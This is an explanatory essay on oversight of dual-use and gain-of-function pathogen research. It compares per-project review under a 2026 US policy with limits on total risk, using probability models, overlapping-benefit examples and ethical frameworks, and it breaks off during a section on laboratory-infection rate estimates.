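# Judging dual-use research one project at a time or by its total risk

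## What is dual-use research, and how is one project reviewed?

Dual-use research of concern is life-science research with a good purpose whose results or products someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. A study of how a virus enters lung cells may help scientists design a vaccine, but it may also help someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Governments have argued for more than two decades about which of these studies to fund and under what safeguards. They have mostly settled on per-project review, in which reviewers judge each proposal by its own risks and benefits, without counting the risk from projects already approved. Whether many such decisions can let the total risk grow too large is a separate question, which is hard to state precisely without knowing what reviewers consider when they judge a single project.

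Much of the argument concerns gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, written for the US Congress, applies the term to any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. That would include the harmless bacteria that drug companies engineer to make insulin, but the dispute is over research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, describes this research as altering infectious agents or toxins so that they cause more disease, spread better or infect new hosts, in order to predict how viruses will evolve and to prepare vaccines. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, credits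 the work with advancing knowledge of how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease.

The greatest worry is about potential pandemic pathogens, which are likely to spread well among people and cause severe disease, and to which few people are immune. Rabies is deadly but hardly ever passes between people, so it does not qualify. Seasonal influenza does not qualify either, because most adults have some immunity to it.

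Laboratories handle microbes at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-1 requires little more than a teaching bench and is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. BSL-2 adds restricted access and safety cabinets. BSL-3 adds controlled airflow for microbes that can cause serious disease through the air, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. At BSL-4, the strictest level, workers wear air-supplied suits or handle everything inside sealed cabinets. Containment can fail at any level. A worker who catches an infection from material in the laboratory, called a laboratory-acquired infection, may go home before feeling ill and could infect others. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026), the country's main public funder of medical research, has proposed that institutions report every confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection.

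### The ferret experiments

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that, by 2011, had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could adapt to mammals and which changes in wild strains should cause alarm. Both teams worked in upgraded BSL-3 laboratories, not at BSL-4.

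A US advisory board at first asked the journals to leave out the methods. It reversed itself after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012. Meanwhile, H5N1 researchers had voluntarily paused this line of work until January 2013, as Yandell recounted in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Anthony Fauci, who then headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, defended the experiments in 2012. He argued that a pandemic is more likely to arise in nature than from a laboratory, and that the need to stay ahead of nature justified an experiment that looked risky. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) replies that nobody had carried out a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy broke, and that the work could never have predicted the next pandemic, which was caused by a coronavirus. Wain-Hobson writes for a campaign group, and the claim that nobody had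 done an analysis is sweeping. But the complaint has some support, because the US government had no general policy requiring a dual-use review of such grants until March 2012, after both teams had done the experiments.

### Accident, theft and publication

A virus like the ferret strain could reach the public by several routes, and a safeguard that blocks one may do nothing about another.

A virus can escape by accident, as when a worker catches it or a filter fails. Biosafety refers to the practices and equipment that make this less likely. A virus can also be deliberately stolen or misused, either by an intruder or by a member of staff with access. Biosecurity refers to the defences against this, such as locks, inventories and background checks. A laboratory with very good biosafety can still have poor biosecurity, since an airlock does not stop an employee who is allowed through it.

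Someone can misuse published results by reading the paper and repeating the work elsewhere. The original laboratory's containment, however good, can't prevent this, and nobody can take the paper back. Specialists call such knowledge an information hazard. This danger led the advisory board to ask in 2011 that the methods not be published.

### One proposal under the 2026 policy

The current U.S. rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved on 20 July 2026. The policy bars federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research and for research in "countries of concern". It also defines a lower category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after a review.

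Research falls into the prohibited class if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or better at spreading
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
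- making a host population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

The research must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that fills hospitals until they stop functioning, or the release of information that could cause or enable harm. The ferret experiments were designed to make a dangerous virus spread between mammals, so the same proposal would almost certainly be prohibited today.

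Potential dangerous gain-of-function research is work that could produce one of the same outcomes. Under the policy's definitions, "could" means that experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood"; an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. An experiment therefore needs no special review if the bad outcome is highly unlikely, is subject to review if the chance is non-trivial, and is forbidden if the risk is substantial. The policy does not give a number for any of these terms.

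Opinions of the policy's wording differ sharply. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal office for health emergencies, presents the policy as one clear standard in place of several subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told *Science* that it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive (reproduced in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The microbiologists' society ASM (2026) objects that the definitions are broad enough to label as dangerous some work that already follows existing safety rules. Lipsitch's view seems the fairest as long as the thresholds remain words like "substantial", because two competent panels could disagree about whether the same experiment meets them.

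Suppose an investigator at an American university wants federal money to study why some strains of a bird virus infect mammals and others do not. Before applying, the investigator must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. If the answer is "no", the proposal proceeds as an ordinary one, although the funding agency checks the attestation and the central review body may audit up to a quarter of such answers each year. A purely computational version of the project would be mostly exempt from the prohibition.

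If the answer is "perhaps", the project goes to the university's institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. The policy encourages universities to add members of the local community. The committee and the investigator must write an initial risk-benefit analysis before the application goes to the agency. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate.

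The agency then reads the proposal. If it is inclined to fund it, it asks the committee and the investigator for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan sets out changes to the experiments, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity, restricted access to laboratories and materials, and notifying journals before submitting a manuscript. These measures address theft and publication as well as accidents. The plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and the policy expressly rules out using it as a plan for doing such research safely.

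Both documents then go to the independent third-party review body, a single panel that will serve every federal agency. Its members are to come from microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, law enforcement, ethics and a dozen or so other fields, and intelligence and defence agencies may contribute what they know. The panel should answer within 90 days, or within 30 in a declared emergency or a matter critical to national security. It bases its recommendation on the risk-benefit assessment, which suggests weighing the project's risks against its benefits. But under the policy, the review's aim is to make sure that the project is not of the prohibited kind, which is a different test because it requires classifying the project. The panel also has to work mainly from papers written by the applicant and the applicant's university, though it can ask for more.

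The funding agency makes the decision. The panel's verdict is formally a recommendation, and the policy does not specify what happens if an agency disagrees with it. If the agency funds the project, the investigator and the university committee must accept the mitigation plan as a condition of the grant. The committee then checks at least once a year that the laboratory is following the plan and that the plan still fits the work. If the risk rises, the investigator must stop work and notify the committee and the agency. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited class, the agency must be notified within 24 hours. Failure to recognise or report this can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life-science funds for up to five years.

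Most of this procedure is not yet in place. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant applicants, gives the government 90 days to establish the review body, until 18 October 2026, and 120 days to publish guidance, until 17 November. (The policy itself allows 180 days for guidance in its opening section, which would end on 16 January 2027, but 120 in a later one.) By early December 2026 there was no public sign of either the body or the guidance. An agency may have acted without an announcement, but a delay would not be surprising, since the policy itself came out more than ten months after its own deadline. NIH is keeping every project it has flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research on hold until its requirements are in place. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), 40 projects have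 been paused since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### Earlier American policies, and Canada's licences

The 2026 policy replaces several earlier ones. In 2012 the government told its agencies to review the work they funded on a short list of dangerous agents, and in 2014 it gave universities and other institutions matching duties. Guidance in 2017 added a special review for research that might create or enhance potential pandemic pathogens. The review panel looked at only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged, according to the magazine Reason (2025). A 2024 policy lengthened the list of agents and merged these rules into two categories, which NIH described as dual-use research of concern and research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential". It was due to start on 6 May 2025, but the White House ordered its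 replacement the day before (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The 2026 policy drops the list and covers any biological agent.

American officials have tended to regard their oversight of pathogen research as the strictest in the world, and Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate it was arguably the most rigorous and a model for other governments. The comparison may be fair, since Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022), in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, cite the World Health Organization on the continued lack of governance structures in many countries. But the American rules have always depended on federal funding. The 2026 policy requires universities that take federal money to review their privately funded work too, while a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same.

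Under Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009, anyone who works with human pathogens above the lowest risk group needs a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada, with few exceptions, regardless of who funds the work. A research institution applying for a licence must submit a plan for managing its biosafety and biosecurity risks. The licence covers a place and a range of activities, so the agency does not have to approve each experiment, and it has a record of who is licensed to work with what. But it does not set a limit on the combined risk of all the licences it has issued.

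The American review body will be well placed to see the total risk, at least for federally funded research, because it will receive every flagged proposal from every agency. But the policy includes no instruction to add up the risks. The investigator, the university committee, the panel and the agency must each judge whether a project is too dangerous, but none of them has to consider how much risk other reviewers have already approved.

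## How can acceptable projects add up to an unacceptable risk?

Even if every reviewer correctly approves only projects with a very small risk, the combined risk still depends on how many projects they approve and how long the work continues. Similarly, a player has a one in six chance of rolling a six on a single throw of a die, but a 52% chance of rolling at least one six in four throws.

### The chance of at least one event

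Let p be the chance that one laboratory causes a serious event in one year, such as the escape of a virus that then spreads widely. The chance that the laboratory gets through the year without one is 1 − p. If what happens in one year has no bearing on the next, its chance of getting through two years is (1 − p) × (1 − p). By the same reasoning, the chance that n laboratories all get through y years is (1 − p)^(n·y). The chance of at least one event is the remainder:

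1 − (1 − p)^(n·y)

The exponent, n·y, is the number of laboratory-years. Thirty laboratories working for ten years therefore carry the same risk as 300 working for one.

Suppose a rule allows each laboratory a risk of at most 0.01% a year, or one in 10,000, and every laboratory runs exactly that risk. With 30 laboratories, the chance of at least one event over ten years is about 3%. With 300, it is about 26%, even though every laboratory has followed the rule. These are the highest totals the rule would allow, since a real laboratory might be well below the limit. The 0.01% is only a convenient number, and specialists disagree widely about the true rate.

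Laboratories also differ in their risk, so the formula needs a separate factor for each laboratory-year: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) and so on. When the total is small, it is very close to the sum of the separate risks, so it is easy to see which laboratories contribute most. If 99 laboratories each have a risk of 0.001% a year and one has a risk of 0.5%, the total is about 0.6% a year, and that one laboratory accounts for more than four-fifths of it.

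For 300 laboratories over ten years, the chance of at least one event is 26%, but the expected number of events is 0.3 because some decades would see two or more. The expected number is the better guide to expected harm, since it includes a second pandemic as well as the first.

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) argued that a moderately sized programme of research on new pathogens would pose a substantial risk to human life, even on optimistic assumptions about the chance of an accident.

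### Failures with a shared cause

The formula holds only if laboratories fail independently, and they may not. Several might buy filters from the same faulty batch, or copy a procedure that is meant to kill the virus in samples but leaves some of it alive. How this affects the total depends on whether p already includes the risk from the shared cause.

If accidents share a cause, they bunch together, but their average number stays the same. In the extreme case, all 30 laboratories fail together or not at all. The chance of any event in a given year is then 0.01% instead of about 0.3%, but the event would consist of 30 escapes at once, and a health service that could contain one outbreak would be much less likely to contain 30. The formula therefore overstates the chance of at least one event and does not show how bad the worst year could be.

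A shared cause that is not counted in p adds to the risk. Reviewers could easily miss one, because those who examine one laboratory's procedures may never ask who supplies its filters. If a cause common to all the laboratories has a chance c of occurring each year, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − c)^y × (1 − p)^(n·y). With c at 0.1%, the ten-year risk for 30 laboratories rises from about 3% to 3.9%.

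Uncertainty about the true rate also links the laboratories' risks, because an estimate that is wrong for one laboratory is probably wrong for all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk per laboratory-year is 0.001% and a 10% chance that it is 0.091%. The average is still 0.01%, but the chance of at least one event in 300 laboratories over ten years falls from 26% to about 12%. However, if the higher rate is correct, that chance is 93%, and the laboratories would cause nearly three events on average.

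The chance of at least one disaster depends only on what happens before the first one, so it is not affected by the extra care laboratories would presumably take afterward.

### The case for letting the total grow

The 26% leaves out anything that 3,000 laboratory-years of research might achieve. Suppose that reviewers measure expected benefit and expected harm in the same unit, such as lives, and approve a project only if the benefit is greater. The total expected net benefit is then positive and grows with every approval. This holds even if projects share causes of failure, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent. A limit on total risk would eventually stop a project that, on average, saves more lives than it takes.

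In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the NIH, Selgelid (2016) describes a hypothetical dangerous project that a reviewer who goes by expected deaths should approve. Without the research, there is a 10% chance that H5N1 evolves naturally into a pandemic that kills 100 million people, which makes 10 million expected deaths. The research has a 50% chance of producing control measures that would cut the toll of that pandemic to 40 million. It also brings a 1.1% chance that an accident or a malicious act starts a pandemic, which in the worst case kills 2.5 billion. Multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding the results gives 9.66 million expected deaths with the research, fewer than the 10 million without it.

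This argument is valid, so the total can be bad only if one of its premises is false. Reviewers may not be checking whether each project's benefit exceeds its harm, or they may be getting the answer wrong. The benefits and harms of different projects may not simply add. Expected value may be the wrong standard for risks of this kind, or there may be no single reviewer whose refusal is final.

### Ceilings that take no account of benefit

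A project's risk can be below a reviewer's ceiling even if the project isn't worth doing. Suppose a project has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Its expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year, so it would have to save more than 1,000 lives a year, on average, to be worth doing. A reviewer who checked only that the risk was below a higher ceiling would approve it even if it saved nobody. If reviewers approved enough projects this way, the total harm could far exceed the total benefit.

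The 2026 American policy is at least partly open to this criticism, because a project outside the prohibited class can still have little value.

Another weakness of a per-project ceiling is that its effect depends on how applicants divide up their work. A laboratory could split one proposal that exceeds the ceiling into ten that do not, with the same combined risk. A reviewer who compared benefit with harm would be harder to mislead this way, because dividing the work also divides the benefit. A better test for each project would fix both problems without a limit on the total.

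### Benefits that overlap

A reviewer who compares benefit with harm can still go wrong by judging each project as if it were the only one. Suppose that seven laboratories propose similar studies of the same virus, each with 3 units of expected harm. Whichever study goes first yields 10 units of benefit, and each later one yields half as much as the one before, because much of what it finds is already known.

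| Studies approved | Benefit of the latest study | Total benefit | Total harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 18.8 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 19.4 | 15 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 19.7 | 18 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 0.16 | 19.8 | 21 | −1.2 |

Compared on its own with doing no research, each study passes easily, with 10 units of benefit against 3 of harm. A reviewer who approved all seven on this basis would expect 70 units of benefit. Together the studies yield only 19.8, against 21 units of harm, so approving none would be better than approving all seven. The best choice is to approve two. Each study from the third onwards does more harm than good, but the programme's total benefit exceeds its total harm until the seventh is added, so a funder who checked only that the whole programme was worthwhile could miss the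 problem for a long time.

Selgelid's example gives the same result if several projects look for the same control measures. Suppose each project has the same chance of finding them as in the original example, independent of the others, and adds its own risk of an accident. Suppose also that finding them twice is no better than finding them once. One project lowers expected deaths from 10 million to 9.66 million. Two lower them only to about 9.8 million, and three raise them to about 10.3 million, more than with no research. Yet a reviewer who compared any one of the three by itself with doing no research would approve it.

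Economists met this problem when evaluating public policy. In *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Program Benefit in a Complex Policy Environment*, Hoehn and Randall (1982) showed that if the parts of a programme are substitutes for one another, valuing each separately and adding up the results overstates the benefit of the whole. A substitute is worth more the earlier it comes in the sequence, although the order does not change the total benefit. They tested this by asking people how much they valued programmes to improve visibility through cleaner air in different regions of the United States. The regional programmes were substitutes, and the error from valuing them separately was large enough to matter.

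Hoehn and Randall (1985), in *A Theory of Benefit Cost Analysis for Complex Regulatory Programs*, found that piecemeal evaluation usually means overestimating total benefits and misjudging priorities. They traced the method to a time when officials used it mainly for isolated water projects, where it made more sense. They also cited a study of freight regulation in which the conventional method misstated the net effect by 300 to 400%.

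Research differs from cleaner air, but its benefits are likely to overlap because a discovery only has to be made once. In *Scientists aren't always the best people to evaluate the risks*, Beard counts six severe influenza pandemics since 1700 and argues that even a moderate chance of an effective treatment would probably make this research worthwhile. This is a strong argument for the first project with such a chance, but a much weaker one for the tenth project seeking the same treatment.

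Safer research can also offer some of the same benefits as dangerous research. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) criticised American guidance on replacing dangerous experiments with alternatives because it didn't address how different experiments can serve the same values. If a safe study of wild strains would help vaccine designers nearly as much as an experiment that creates a new strain, the experiment's benefit is only the small amount it would add. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* makes a similar point about funding, recommending asking which use of time and money would bring the greatest gain instead of asking whether a study is better than no study.

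Valuing projects one at a time can also understate their combined value. Hoehn and Randall found that this happens when the parts of a programme are complements. A catalogue of dangerous mutations may be worth little without a surveillance network that can look for them, and the network may be worth more with the catalogue. A reviewer might therefore reject either one on its own, even though a funder who considered them together could be right to approve both.

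Reviewers can correct for overlap by valuing each project in light of those already approved. They could still take one project at a time if they knew about the others, but the result would depend on which applicant came first. Hoehn and Randall noticed that this is circular, because the value of each part depends on the order, and the sensible order depends on those values. Judging the seven studies together avoids this problem but doesn't produce a fixed limit. If better containment cut the harm of each study from 3 units to 1, the best number of studies would rise from two to four.

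### Errors that don't cancel out

Nobody knows the true benefit or harm of a proposed experiment, so reviewers have to estimate both. If their errors were random and unrelated, they would tend to cancel out over many projects, but errors in the same direction accumulate. Suppose each of 100 projects brings 2 units of benefit and 3 units of harm, but reviewers estimate the harm at 1 unit. They would expect a total gain of 100 units, and the projects would produce a total loss of 100.

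Risk estimates for different projects may tend to err in the same direction, by being too low. The applicants and universities who write the American risk-benefit assessments want their projects to go ahead. Reviewers can also easily ignore near misses, as Beard points out. Incidents with smallpox, anthrax and bird flu had caused no infections, so a record of actual infections would leave them out. Beard allows that some of these incidents may have posed little danger, but counting all of them as evidence of safety would bias every estimate that used the record.

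Even when risk estimates are unbiased overall, the approved projects can also include a disproportionate share of underestimated risks, because a project that seems safer than it really is will be more likely to pass than one that seems more dangerous than it really is. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) extends it to people who accept any option whose estimate passes a threshold, which is closer to what a review panel does.

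How much this matters depends on the quality of the proposals. Suppose their true net values average zero, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, and reviewers' errors have the same average and spread. If reviewers approve every proposal that looks positive, the approved projects will seem to be worth 1.13 on average but really be worth 0.56, so their total value is still positive. Now suppose the proposals average −1, so that most would do more harm than good. Reviewers will approve about a quarter of them. Those projects will seem to be worth 0.83 on average, but their true average is about −0.08, so together they do slightly more harm than good.

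Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what is typical for projects of its kind, and adjusting it more when the evidence is weak. Reviewers can do this one project at a time. Correcting an error that all the estimates share requires comparing predictions with results across many projects, but reviewers can then apply the correction in each review. Neither problem shows that total risk needs a limit, although a limit might offer some protection while nobody knows how large the errors are.

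### Projects that affect one another

The additive argument also fails if one project makes another more dangerous. One team might publish a way to help a virus spread, and another a way to help a similar virus escape a vaccine. Either result alone might be of little use to an attacker, but the two together could be very useful. Two projects that each had 2 units of benefit and 1 of harm would look acceptable separately, but they would be unacceptable together if their combined benefit were 4 and their combined harm were 6.

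A project may also lead to further projects elsewhere. Selgelid reports the concern that, as scientists do and publish more of this work, others will repeat it in countries or institutions with weaker safeguards. A careful reviewer could count that danger among the original project's risks, but would have to forecast what other laboratories will do, which is hard from a single application.

Interactions between projects may also be helpful. A vaccine from one project could reduce the deaths from an accident in another. Only by assessing the projects together can reviewers tell which effect is larger. Like overlapping benefits, this is a reason to assess the whole portfolio, and doing so might lead reviewers to approve more work instead of less.

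### Catastrophes, and people who gain nothing

All the arguments so far are based on the aim of maximising expected benefit minus expected harm. Selgelid questions this aim with two gambles on a die. In the first, a player wins $7 on a six and loses $1 otherwise, for an average gain of 33 cents. In the second, the player loses $100,000 on a six and wins $20,001 otherwise, for an average gain of 83 cents. Hardly anyone without a fortune would take the second gamble, though its average gain is higher.

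Repeating a small, favourable bet makes it safer, because the wins and losses average out. Repetition doesn't protect a gambler who bets so much that one early loss ends the game. A society that funds dangerous research for decades could be in the same position if one pandemic would outweigh many years of benefits. A pandemic might come before the research has produced the gain expected on average.

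But a dislike of catastrophe doesn't always require a limit on total risk. Suppose people regard a death in a pandemic as three times as bad as a death from an ordinary cause. Reviewers can multiply each project's expected pandemic deaths by three, reject the projects that no longer pass, and add up the rest as before. A limit on total risk is needed only if people care about the overall chance of catastrophe in a way that no weighting of single projects can capture, for example if they refuse to let it exceed a certain level whatever the expected gain.

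Selgelid discusses a rule of roughly that kind from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which society should avoid a course of action if its chance of catastrophe exceeds a threshold. The result depends on what counts as a course of action. If the threshold is 1% over ten years, a single laboratory at the invented ceiling of 0.01% a year would pass with a risk of 0.1%, but the 30 laboratories together would fail with a risk of 3%. It is hard to see why the threshold should apply only to single projects, since the people at risk have no reason to care how administrators divide the work.

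A weakness of this rule is that doing nothing may also cross the threshold. In Selgelid's example, the chance of a pandemic is already 10% without the research and about 11% with it, so the rule would forbid both options and needs some way to compare them. Another possible rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin would reject the research, because 2.5 billion deaths are worse than 100 million. But it ignores probability, so it would ban even the first project, however great the benefits, and cannot help in setting a limit.

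Even when the total is favourable, the risks and benefits may be unfairly divided. Beard argues that companies may find it more profitable to treat seasonal influenza in rich countries than to prepare for a pandemic, while a pandemic from a laboratory would do the most harm to people who cannot afford good medical care. Beard considers this a more serious moral objection than the difficulty of measuring the risk. Resnik (2024), in *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, also treats the distribution of risk as an ethical question separate from how well laboratories assess and manage risk. Adding up lives saved and lost cannot settle that question, because the people who are saved and the people who die are different.

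### Many deciders, one approval

Under per-project review, one reviewer's refusal may not stop a project, because another funder may support it or it may go ahead in a country that allows it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that harmful projects are more likely to go ahead when several decision-makers can each approve them, even if all of them are well-meaning and unbiased.

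They imagine N agents, each able to carry out an initiative alone. Each agent estimates the initiative's value to the common good, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a chance q of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which has the same form as the accident formula. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one agent makes it rises to about 50% with four agents and about 97% with 20.

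The problem arises because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. The average estimate of a large group may be very accurate, but the most optimistic estimate gets further from the truth as the group grows. Misjudgments hinder beneficial initiatives much less, because if one agent is too cautious, another will probably act.

This model fits the publication of dangerous information especially well. In one of the hypothetical cases that Bostrom and colleagues describe, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference, and the others' restraint no longer matters. The model fits laboratory accidents less well, because each laboratory that repeats a dangerous experiment adds its own risk.

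The curse works in reverse when any one of several bodies can block an initiative. The most pessimistic body then decides, so good projects fail too often. Both versions may affect dual-use research. Either the university committee or the agency can block a flagged American proposal, which could make review within the country too strict. But the same experiment may need only one willing government or private funder anywhere in the world. Bostrom and colleagues note that obeying national laws doesn't solve the problem between nations, because the country with the most favourable view is the most likely to allow the work.

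They suggest several remedies. Agents can share their information, hold a vote, or leave the decision to an institution that acts for all of them. American microbiologists similarly paused research on recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources) in 1974, until a conference at Asilomar in 1975 could agree on guidelines. Agents who cannot communicate can each require a higher estimated value before acting. If initiatives are equally likely to be good or bad, and their true values have the same spread as the errors in the agents' estimates, two agents should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1.

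Critics have disputed how often the curse matters. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepts the mathematics but argues that existing institutions often deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch them. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to treating the curse as a flaw in every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues largely agree, since agents in their model who allow for the curse can avoid much of the loss.

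A more basic objection, raised in the online essay *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that the historical record does not clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in earlier centuries the curse may have offset too much deference to authority.

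The historical objection is strong for science in general but weaker for research that could cause a pandemic, because a long run of good outcomes does not rule out a small chance of a disaster that would outweigh them. Armstrong also treats gain-of-function research on influenza as an exception to the reassuring view. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviews by colleagues with similar priorities, and general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge. Science developed these tools for ordinary problems, and Armstrong sees no reason to think they are suited to rare and extreme ones.

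The unilateralist's curse is a reason to make some decisions jointly, or to make each body stricter as the number of bodies grows, but it isn't by itself a reason to limit total risk. However, a limit in one country would achieve less if the work could move to another, so anyone who proposes a limit also has to deal with the problem of bodies deciding independently.

### Ethical frameworks for one project and for many

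In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act makes no noticeable difference to anyone.

This does not apply directly to laboratories, because a small chance of a huge harm is different from a certain harm that is too small to feel. The laboratory-year with 1,000 expected deaths adds substantially to the total by itself, and a reviewer can count it without considering any other laboratory. Parfit's warning against ignoring small chances is more relevant. If engineers ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk in a nuclear reactor, and there were many reactors with many parts, a catastrophe would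 come fairly soon. Reviewers should likewise multiply small probabilities by large harms instead of treating them as zero. That improves per-project review, and the additive argument still holds. Parfit's point about sets of acts becomes important when projects interact, because then the harm may not appear in any project reviewed alone.

Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The Ethics of Biosafety Considerations in Gain-of-Function Research*, start from the rules that protect people in medical experiments. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 requires an experiment to promise results that are good for society and that no other method could provide, and its risk to be in proportion to its humanitarian importance. Evans and colleagues argue that the same principles should apply to research that threatens public health, even if it has no human subjects.

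The condition about other methods makes this framework stricter than weighing benefit against harm, because it would exclude a dangerous project if a safer one could provide the same results. A reviewer who took the condition seriously would also ask whether other laboratories were already about to provide those results, which would exclude some of the seven overlapping studies. But if there were a hundred dangerous projects, each with a valuable result that no other method could provide, the framework would give reviewers no obvious reason to stop after approving fifty, so it mainly supports better per-project review.

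So does most of Selgelid's own framework, which sets out eight considerations for judging a study:

- how important the research question is
- how likely the study is to answer it and to bring benefits that outweigh the risks
- how far the researchers have reduced the risks
- how manageable the remaining risks are
- how fairly the risks and benefits fall on different people
- how well the decision reflects the values of the public
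- how good the evidence is
- how far other countries accept the research

Each of Selgelid's eight considerations is a matter of degree, and a study that does badly on one may make up for it on another. Selgelid rejects a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable studies, and doubts that any formula could draw one. That is sensible for a single study, since importance and fairness do come in degrees, but it leaves a gap over many studies because none of the considerations directly addresses how much risk society is already carrying. The closest is the one about public values, which for Selgelid include people's attitudes to taking risks. If the public wanted to keep the overall chance of research causing a pandemic below some level, officials would have an ethical reason to limit the total risk.

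Selgelid also discusses a principle that bears more directly on total risk. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. People endanger one another on the roads without asking permission, for example, and most of them gain from being able to travel. Selgelid thinks Hansson's condition is too strict if it is absolute, since a small unfairness might be worth a large benefit. He prefers to say that imposing a risk is more acceptable the better the system meets this condition.

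Nobody can apply even this milder version to one project at a time. A villager far from any laboratory may gain nothing from a particular experiment but a good deal from influenza research as a whole. Whether the exchange is fair depends on all the risks that laboratories impose on the villager and all the benefits the villager receives. Among the frameworks here, Hansson's gives the clearest reason to judge the total. If the risks to some people grew faster than their benefits, it could justify either a limit or, instead, wider sharing of vaccines and treatments, but it doesn't specify what the limit should be.

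## What have estimates of the total risk found, and why do they differ?

The 0.01% in the earlier examples was invented. Several researchers have tried to estimate the actual chance that a laboratory working with a deadly, airborne influenza virus starts a pandemic in a given year. In the best-known exchange, Marc Lipsitch and the health-security specialist Thomas Inglesby put it at up to 0.1%, while Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam ferret experiments, put it at no more than about 3 in 100 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of tens of millions, although both started from the same American accident record.

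Most estimates follow the same steps. The analyst divides the number of laboratory-acquired infections by the number of laboratory-years to get an infection rate, then multiplies it by the chance that one infected worker starts an epidemic that nobody can stop. Multiplying the result by the likely death toll gives the expected deaths. To get a total for many laboratories, the analyst uses the accumulation formula.

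### Four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years

American institutions that hold "select agents", the pathogens and toxins the federal government lists as most dangerous, must register and report any theft, loss or release. From 2004 to 2010, an average of 292 institutions were registered, for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years. They reported 11 laboratory-acquired infections, four of them at BSL-3. The four BSL-3 infections give a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

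Lipsitch and Galvani used this rate to calculate that ten laboratories working for ten years at American BSL-3 standards would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one worker being infected. They cited an estimate that an influenza infection would have at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives about a 2% chance of a pandemic over the decade.

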